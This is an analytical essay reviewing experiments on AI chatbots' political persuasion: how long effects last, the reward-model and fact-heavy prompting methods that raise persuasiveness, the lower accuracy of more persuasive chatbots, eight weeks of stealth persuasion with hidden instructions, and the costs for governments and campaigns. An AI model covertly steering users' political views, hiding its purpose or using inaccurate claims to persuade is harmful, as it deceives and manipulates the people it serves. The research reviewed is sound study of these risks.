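A shift in political views that lasts only a few hours matters little to a government unless it happens on election day. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent responded. Vargiu and Nai repeat the usual summary that about a third of the effect remained. That figure measures how much of each person's immediate change was still visible at the follow-up. The method is sensitive, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment because it also counts people whose answers changed for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

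When the two randomly assigned groups were compared again, which is the more direct test, about a quarter of the original gap in candidate preference remained. That is roughly 0.75 points on the 100-point scale, too little to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues used simulations to show that a study of this size would often miss a small but real remaining effect. This is a fair defence, but the result still makes the claim that a third of the effect persists less certain.

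Hackenburg and colleagues have since provided better evidence. In September 2026 they resurveyed 2,782 people from their first three studies, most of them about ten months after the conversation and some after five. Among those people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9 points (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero.

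An effect of this size after ten months is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers, because few people would still remember to be polite about the same proposal. But it also means that estimates in which half of all changed minds stay changed for a year are far too high for a single conversation. Fading matters less to an election campaign, which knows the date of the vote and can time its messages. A government that wants lasting belief in its right to rule has to keep persuading people, and so do its opponents, so fading effects favour whoever can talk to people most often. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, since both teams measured what remained after short ones.

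### From views to actions

In theory, private changes of mind have little effect on a dictatorship until people act on them, so studies of behaviour are especially useful here. In the fourth study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more. When participants received another £1 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

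For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade them to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in a first experiment, and by 19.7 points in a second that used newer models and instructions designed to prompt action.

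Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and the eight in the second, how much a version raised support for a petition was almost unrelated to how much it raised signing. Instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, although even they raised signing by 16.2 points. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. The separation between attitudes and signing is more believable, however, because attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

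In Kuran's account of revolutions, people can start to act without changing their minds, and an AI model might likewise get sympathisers to act without persuading anyone. But Kuran's citizens stay silent because they fear punishment and expect to be alone, and none of the petition experiments altered either of these. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions as relatively low-cost, and a British adult who signs a petition to protect trees risks a few unwanted emails.

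### Trust in elections and governments

None of the experiments so far measured trust in government, belief that an election was fair, or support for democracy, though some covered related subjects. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, American and Canadian participants could choose to discuss democracy and election integrity, and Polish participants could choose judicial independence or freedom of the press. But whatever they discussed, the researchers measured which candidate they preferred. One of the British petitions asked for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Someone who signs it may think the electoral system is illegitimate, or may trust parliament enough to ask it for a reform.

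*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) measured a belief about legitimacy, participants' confidence in the integrity of elections, before the treatment, straight afterwards and at a later follow-up. The treatment was inoculation, which means preparing people for a false rumour so that they are less likely to believe it. The study therefore tests whether AI can help protect confidence in elections, not whether a chatbot can talk people out of it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that other researchers have used AI to persuade people both to abandon conspiracy beliefs and to adopt them. These beliefs are more closely related to legitimacy than views on the minimum wage are, since many conspiracy theories are about alleged secret crimes by a government. But a person can believe that officials hid the truth about one event and still accept their right to govern.

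AI's effect on belief in a whole system of government has not been measured directly, and a 10-point shift on a policy is not a good guide to it. Nicholson and Huang's survey in China suggested that people can trust a government without supporting one of its policies, so a chatbot could change many minds about the policy without affecting that trust.

Lin and colleagues' secondary results suggest that persuasion often affects only views close to the subject discussed. In Massachusetts, the chatbot that argued for the ballot measure made strong opponents 17.2 points more favourable to legal psychedelics and 7.6 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general. It had no detectable effect on their views about cannabis or about state versus federal legalisation, the topic closest to the question of who should decide. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the study could have missed small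 effects. The much larger American election experiment showed the same pattern. The chatbots moved preferences between Harris and Trump, but the gap in people's feelings was zero toward the Democratic Party and 0.3 points toward the Republican Party. In Canada and Poland, some of the effect did spread. Feelings toward the parties or their voters shifted by 2 to 5 points, compared with 10 points for candidate preference.

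If an argument about a candidate barely changes how people feel about the candidate's party, an argument about a policy is unlikely to change their feelings about the constitution much. Beetham's view implies an exception for policies by which people judge the government's right to rule.

The effect on legitimacy could also be larger than the policy results imply. Opinions about Trump were hard to move because people had spent years forming them, whereas few had thought much about psychedelics. Belief in a country's basic form of government is probably also hard to move, since schools, families and daily life all reinforce it. But hardly anyone has personally checked whether officials counted last year's votes honestly. On a factual question like that, a fluent and well-informed chatbot might move people as far as it did on psychedelics in Massachusetts, and believing the count was false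 directly affects who people think has the right to govern.

### What paid volunteers can and cannot show

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that conversations cause the shifts, at least in the people who have them. They are much weaker evidence about effects across a population. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research of this kind forces exposure. The participants signed up for surveys, were paid and had to keep talking for a minimum number of turns. A referee of the American study noted that people willing to chat with an AI system for several minutes may be unusually open to its arguments.

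The average effect across a country depends on how many people would have such a conversation without being paid. If a tenth of the population did, and they responded like the British participants, the average effect across the whole population, including people who never had the conversation, would be about 1.3 points on the day and 0.2 points after ten months. An assistant that people already use for other things has a larger audience, but its users did not come for a 14-minute argument about policy, so the figures for overt persuasion may not apply to them.

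Participants' expectations also matter, but sources disagree about what they were. Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), states that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to their published procedure, Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the AI was neutral and explained its real purpose only afterwards. If so, the results describe people who trusted the chatbot to be impartial, as many users of ordinary assistants presumably do. Suspicion might reduce the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but a warning may do more than a label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before the conversation.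 One study also told some of them about the motives of the particular model they would face. As the title indicates, this gave some protection.

Evidence from dictatorships matters most for legitimacy and is the hardest to get. People in the United States, Canada, Poland and Britain can tell a researcher what they think of the government without fear, but participants in a dictatorship might hide any change of mind from the survey, the assistant or both. A list experiment, which asks people only how many statements on a list they agree with, would help with the survey. To measure a chatbot conversation's effect on hidden support for one-party rule, researchers would need one pair of lists for people who had the conversation and another for people who did not. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 0.8, reliably detecting a shift of 2 percentage points would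 take roughly 200,000 participants, while detecting a 10-point shift would take about 8,000. An experiment of feasible size could therefore detect a large drop in support for a dictatorship, but it would probably miss the small shifts that one conversation usually produces in settled opinions.

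## What makes a chatbot persuasive

Average shifts in opinion hide large differences between chatbots. In the biggest experiment on AI persuasion, conversations with a tiny model moved political views by about 1 point on a 100-point scale, while conversations with one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by almost 12. If model size explained most of this gap, only the few companies that build the largest models could persuade people on a large scale, and a government would need one of them to cooperate. If training and instructions explain more of it, many more governments could persuade people on that scale.

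Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three studies of British adults, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Participants rated one of 707 political positions, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the position again. Control groups had no persuasive conversation.

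A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views about 3 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which moved them by 6.1 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. This is consistent with the later finding that about a seventh remains after most of a year.

### Size, training, instructions and personal data

A large commercial model and a small free one differ in size, training and behaviour, so comparing them reveals little about why one persuades better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore varied these things separately. To isolate size, they gave the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations to ten open models, which anyone can download and modify. To isolate post-training, they ran the same model with and without extra training for persuasion. They also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions and randomized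 whether the model received information about the person it was talking to.

| What changed | Shift without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Persuasion training (reward model) for a small open model | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| The same training for companies' finished models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
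| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Larger models are more persuasive, but the gain from size is small. Among the identically trained open models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Among the companies' own models, the link between size and persuasion was too weak to distinguish from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which outside estimates suggest took about five and twelve times as much computing power to train. It also beat its own August 2024 version, which was probably the same size, by about as much as the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Only OpenAI knows what it changed between the two versions, and it may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

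The paper's best-known finding is that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent and prompting by 27 per cent. The 51 per cent gain was in the small open model, which started from a low base. The same technique made the companies' models only about 6 per cent more persuasive.

Personal data made the least difference. Many people have feared individually tailored messages since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy was accused of using personal data to target voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring, and none added more than 1 point. The simplest gave the model the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. The more elaborate ones also used facts such as age, education and party during training. This is good evidence that a few facts about someone do not make a chatbot much more persuasive, but the experiment did not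 test an assistant that has far more information about someone after handling their questions for years.

### How a reward model chooses a reply

The researchers tried two kinds of training for persuasion. In the simpler one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This added an estimated 0.3 points, but the true effect could be zero. The method that worked has four steps and uses a reward model, a second AI model that scores the chatbot's possible replies.

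1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations from the first study, along with each person's ratings before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, ending after the first exchange, the second exchange and so on. The reward model could then learn to judge a conversation that was still going on.
3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict such things as the person's next message and whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up. These extra tasks made it less likely to memorise quirks of the training data.
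4. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies to every message. The reward model scored all of them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

If one draft about rail fares has a predicted effect of 6 points and another has 9, the user sees the second and never learns that there were others. The chatbot itself is unchanged and its drafts are no better than before, but the user sees only those predicted to be most persuasive.

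This also suggests why the companies' models gained so little. Hackenburg and colleagues think those models write more consistent drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also regard their results as a lower limit, because the reward model chose only between drafts written under the same instructions. It could not switch from telling a story to citing evidence when that would have suited the conversation better.

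### More claims, more persuasion

The most persuasive instructions told the model to lead with facts and research that the user was unlikely to know. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions they tested, and 75 per cent among the companies' models.

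The third study, which used only companies' models, gives the clearest view.

| Instructions to the model | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with basic instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Mix any of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
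| Basic ("be as persuasive as you can") | 4.3 | 0 |
| Listen first, then argue | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Appeal to the user's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The instructions that produced the most claims were also the most persuasive, and the two sets that produced the fewest were the two least persuasive. The pattern is looser in between. Models that tried to show that other people agreed made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as models with basic instructions, and did slightly worse. Models that argued as in a debate made about as many claims and did 2 points better, so the content of the claims matters too. Adding claims also seems to have diminishing returns. The instructions to give facts added more than 17 claims but only 2.8 points, or about 0.16 points per claim.

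The number of claims explains even less of the reward model's success. In the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps claims that better suited the person or the moment.

The contest between AI and elite debaters offers a separate test of whether making more checkable claims increases persuasion. After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more of these claims, but this was only 1.6 more per conversation because they had made so few before. At 0.3 points per claim, the expected improvement was about half a point, which is compatible with the small and uncertain improvement Hackenburg and colleagues found. The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed and length, as expected if claim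 volume matters, but that restriction cut everything it wrote, including its questions and expressions of sympathy. Claim volume seems to be the best single explanation of why some chatbots persuade better than others, but it leaves a good deal unexplained.

Chatbots argue in a similar way even when they aren't told to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models in everyday conversations and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of the conversations, mostly appeals to logic and numbers. A government that wanted a fact-heavy persuader would only have to strengthen a tendency that assistants already have.

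### Accuracy and false claims

More persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 per cent as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to give facts and evidence, and 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly. The reward model made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, while training them to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not more persuasive.

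The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to persuade best moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. In a few minutes, these chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, of which roughly seven (30 per cent) were inaccurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which about one (16 per cent) was inaccurate.

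These accuracy ratings are probably reliable for large comparisons. On a sample of 198 messages, they agreed closely with the ratings of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But all of those messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so nobody has checked the ratings for the other models in the same way. All the models date from before the summer of 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate.

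The false claims do not seem to have made these chatbots persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the versions they tested, chatbots that made more false claims were no more persuasive than chatbots that made the same number of claims with fewer false ones.

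If people cannot tell true claims from false ones, a false claim will persuade them about as much as a true one. A government with a good record could defend itself with true claims alone. A chatbot defending a government with a bad record has fewer favourable facts to use, so if it makes 20 claims, it is more likely to invent some of them.

Chatbots may be more persuasive when they defend the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) explains the argument that true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, which gives a chatbot more material to use. But as the title indicates, chatbots can also talk people into false beliefs.

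The advantage of arguing for a true answer may depend on how confident people are to begin with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares AI persuaders arguing for true answers with ones arguing for false answers. In the first trials, where average initial confidence was 90, the persuaders succeeded 82 per cent of the time with true answers and 60 per cent with false ones. In the final trials, where average confidence was 47, they succeeded 81 and 78 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants presumably also had more experience with the AI by then, so confidence may not be the only reason for the change. If lower confidence is part of the reason, people are least protected from false arguments on questions they cannot check themselves, such as whether officials counted the votes honestly.

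### What weakens the effect

Knowing that they are talking to an AI does not protect people from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested 1,500 British adults using the fact-heavy instructions from the *Science* paper and a newer OpenAI model. They chose 60 issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. Participants who saw no label moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position, and almost all of them realised that they were talking to an AI. Those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1 points. A third group moved only 6.3 points after seeing both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide its purpose.

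A chatbot's stated nationality made no detectable difference to its persuasiveness either. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced the same GPT-4o model to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". The model then argued against their views on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Before the conversation, participants who expected a Chinese model trusted its goodwill and integrity less, though not its competence, but they moved toward its position about as much as the others did. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference, especially on surveillance alone. Neither topic was about China, and people might be more guarded if a Chinese chatbot defended China's government.

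A chatbot is less persuasive when people have been told that it is against their side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, for example that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party, which reduced the change in their views by 23 per cent. A stronger version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced it by 28 per cent. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. People who saw the stronger message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

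In that experiment ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus and had instructions to be truthful, so the message about bias made people less likely to accept a correction. A government could use the same tactic against an assistant it does not control. Calling a foreign assistant an enemy mouthpiece costs much less than blocking it, and might reduce its effect by about a quarter on people who believe the accusation. Whether this works in a dictatorship probably depends on how much people trust the government making the accusation.

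A general warning can make chatbots less persuasive without accusing any particular company. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested such a warning in experiments with 3,208 Americans. It explained in a few sentences that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that the chatbot may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half, but this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale because many of the shifts were small to begin with. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue gave no detectable extra protection. The warning did not noticeably reduce trust in AI in general, so it seems to have made people more careful about political persuasion specifically.

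Longer lessons can also help people resist AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people played the part of a model in training made them less likely to give in. The reason is unclear, because neither their trust in AI nor how much they thought they knew about it predicted who would resist.

These experiments suggest that people resist persuasion when they think about what a chatbot may be trying to do, and that knowing what it is or where it comes from does little to help them resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that disclosure of a chatbot's purpose depends on what its operator chooses to report, and a government that has secretly slanted an assistant has no reason to report it. Schools and independent media could still give the general warning. But participants in the experiments received it just before a single conversation,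 and its effect may wear off for people who use an assistant every day.

### Who can build a persuasive chatbot

A government can get a persuasive chatbot without relying on a company that builds the most advanced models. The instructions to give facts and evidence fit in a paragraph and cost nothing. Large open models are also persuasive without special training. In the first study, the largest one shifted people's views by 8.7 points after ordinary training for conversation, compared with 8.4 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

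Llama 3.1 8B is an open model small enough to run on a laptop. With the reward model, its effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as GPT-4o's. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards that companies put on their own models.

That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment doesn't fully prove it. The small model wrote the replies, but a version of GPT-4o chose between them. The researchers had trained that version through OpenAI's service, which OpenAI could refuse to a government. An open model could choose the replies instead, but the researchers didn't test how well that would work.

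Training data may be harder to get than computing power. The reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations with people who were free to say what they thought before and after. In a dictatorship, many people would tell a government survey that they agreed even if they didn't. A reward model trained on their answers would learn which replies get people to say they agree, which may not be the replies that change their minds. A government could pay people abroad to give honest ratings, as the researchers did in Britain, but arguments that work on British adults might not work on its own citizens.

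## Persuasion in ordinary use and in elections

The experiments on overt persuasion show what happens once a person is in a political conversation with a chatbot, but few people have such conversations outside the laboratory. People usually open an assistant for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a trip, so a company that wanted to change their political views would have to slip its arguments into those conversations. In a large field experiment, eight weeks of this stealth persuasion moved people's views only about a tenth as far as a single overt conversation. A campaign with its own chatbot would first have to get voters to talk to it, and campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 American midterm elections seem to have received few replies.

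### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested stealth persuasion on people who were using an assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, like the commercial products, and emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. For four weeks the researchers paid them to try the assistant on tasks such as planning trips, and people who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences.

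In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into two groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, poverty or a similar subject, the assistant was to explain the idea in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. The other 1,738 people used the same assistant without the instruction. Users in both groups could earn $4 a week by holding at least ten conversations.

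Basic income should have been an easy subject for a hidden persuader. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it connects naturally with everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

The final survey included a short conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot openly argued against the views on basic income held by 632 people who had used the ordinary assistant, and it talked about autumn with everyone else.

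| Outcome (margin of error in brackets) | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the attitude scale (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Feeling that the AI was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Feeling that the AI was biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

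The stealth effect on the attitude scale barely passed Velez and colleagues' preregistered statistical test. The effect is about as large as that of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate. On the yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the effect could be zero or nearly 4 points. The researchers also asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys. They detected no effect in any of them and found no clear sign that one was building up.

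### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Many people in the treated group never received the message. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the treated group had seen a mention. Without these changes, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

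Even when the assistant mentioned the topic, it did not always argue its assigned side. When it was supposed to argue against basic income, it often began with the policy's benefits and then expressed some doubt. Only 44 per cent of the treated group had at least one conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never heard the argument. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on the rest, its effect on the people it reached was roughly 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51), about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Poor reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of the message explains a factor of about five.

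The same two models did persuade people when they argued overtly, moving views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate test with a different sample. But in the stealth conversations, the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt ones. If persuasion depends largely on how many claims a chatbot can make, we should expect a couple of sentences to have little effect.

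Timing probably matters too. The survey measured the overt conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a stealthy argument might have come weeks earlier. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in the 24 hours before the survey that gave the assistant an opening to bring up basic income. Among them, the estimated effect on people who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. These respondents were not a random group, so the difference may have other causes, but it is consistent with other researchers' finding that persuasive effects fade.

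Users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for an argument went on to hear an average of 1.9 arguments, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest, but their views didn't visibly move any further. This is the best evidence so far on whether the effects of brief arguments add up, although one extra 54-word argument is a very weak test.

### Slanted answers to questions that people ask

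An earlier pilot on the same platform may be more relevant to a state-controlled assistant than the main result. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It gave half of them a balanced account of social media's effects on mental health. With the other half, it argued that the effects were good, featured supporting sources, and did not volunteer any harms. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income.

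Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 standard deviations. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth and dropped to 0.03 by the ninth. The longest-lasting change was in what people thought experts believed. For eight weeks, those who had used the one-sided version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

The pilot comes close to measuring the effect of omission, because both groups asked about the same subject and one group got an answer with half the evidence missing. But the one-sided assistant also argued for its side, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing evidence from the effect of the advocacy. The participants also raised the subject because the researchers paid them to. Still, when a user asks why the local hospital closed, an assistant can talk about the government simply by answering.

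### What users notice

In May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. The episode made it easy to imagine a company steering millions of users at once, but it was a poor way to persuade people, because users can tell that something is wrong when an answer has nothing to do with their question.

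Velez and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a second AI model check each mention of basic income and remove closing paragraphs that looked forced. Users were still slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, their trust in it did not measurably fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

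The researchers conclude that hidden persuasion harms a company commercially, because users who detect it may leave. Their own data suggest that restrained persuasion does little such harm. Willingness to keep using the assistant fell by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, even though participants knew when they signed up that they might encounter persuasive material, which probably made them more watchful than ordinary users. But they were also paid for their conversations, so the experiment could not show how many people would have quit. A company that argued more forcefully would presumably lose more users. A government that blocks competing assistants has much less reason to worry about losing users, because its citizens cannot switch to another assistant.

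### How often people bring politics to an assistant

A slanted assistant has most influence when users raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes following the news and dealing with government services. About 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. In about 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000, someone asked whom or what to vote for.

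These shares rise as an election approaches. On Election Day in November, about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

Surveys suggest that a much larger share of people seek political help from AI at some point. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September. It found that 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for.

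Anthropic's one in 10,000 is a share of conversations and the pollsters' one in ten is a share of people, so both figures can be right. Someone who asks for voting advice in one of their 500 conversations with an assistant in a year belongs to the 10 per cent, although only 0.2 per cent of their conversations were about how to vote. The poll also included people who only planned to ask, and requests for voting advice probably cluster in the last days before an election. For anyone trying to influence the result, the number of people matters more than the number of conversations, since one conversation just before voting may be enough to change a vote.

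The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to use her vote for mayor of Los Angeles to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude gave her links to voter guides and then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election.

Requests for help deciding how to vote are unusual. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, and *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's data, came to the same conclusion. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know least about these contests, and people in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics were also easy to persuade because they knew little about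 the issue.

An assistant has many more chances to persuade users on some subjects than on others. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, only 0.04 per cent of conversations were about abortion and 0.3 per cent about immigration, but 4.5 per cent were about everyday money and work. A company with a view on abortion would find few chances to express it. A government that wants to look competent has more, because questions about prices, schools, clinics and visas all bear on how well it is doing. But slanting so many answers would also make the bias easier for outside auditors to detect.

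### The cost of getting voters to talk

A campaign that runs its own chatbot must first attract users. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* therefore divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and estimates their combined cost. In its immigration experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for the policy under discussion by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later.

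To find out how much it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If 5 per cent of conversations change a vote, each persuaded voter costs about $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that persuading a voter with video advertisements costs $100.

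That comparison depends on an assumption that favours chatbots. People pay less attention to a real advertisement than to a video in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14 per cent. The $100 estimate uses the lowest answer, 1 per cent, but assumes that the chatbot keeps its full effect. With the median answer, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, far less than by chatbot.

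Reaching enough people is a bigger problem for chatbots than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would win about 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04 per cent of the number who saw it. Recruiting through Prolific would yield only some 5,500 votes, because it has about 110,000 active users in the United States.

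The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested were more persuasive, which would lower the cost of each vote. But a more persuasive chatbot does not make anyone more likely to click on the invitation.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Before the midterms, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day using campaign-approved material. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to give local people a say over new data centres, but adopted the chatbots as another way to make voters feel heard.

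Few voters seem to have responded to such messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Other campaigns may have had different rates. The reply rate is of the same order as that for the paid advertisement on Meta, where just under 1 per cent of viewers had a conversation.

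### From individual voters to an electorate

These figures allow a rough estimate of how far each method could move an election. Suppose 40 per cent of voters use the same assistant and its provider secretly tells it to favour one side. If stealth persuasion moves those users by 1 percentage point, as in the experiment on basic income, the whole electorate moves by 0.4 × 1, or 0.4 points. Given the experiment's margin of error, the shift could range from −0.6 to 1.5 points.

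The 1-point estimate is imprecise, partly because a yes-or-no question misses small changes of view. The full attitude scale allows a better comparison of the two methods. On that scale, stealth persuasion had an effect of 0.034 and the overt conversation 0.36, so stealth persuasion was about 9 per cent as effective. If votes moved in the same proportion, stealth persuasion would shift the vote by about 2 points among users and 0.8 points across the electorate.

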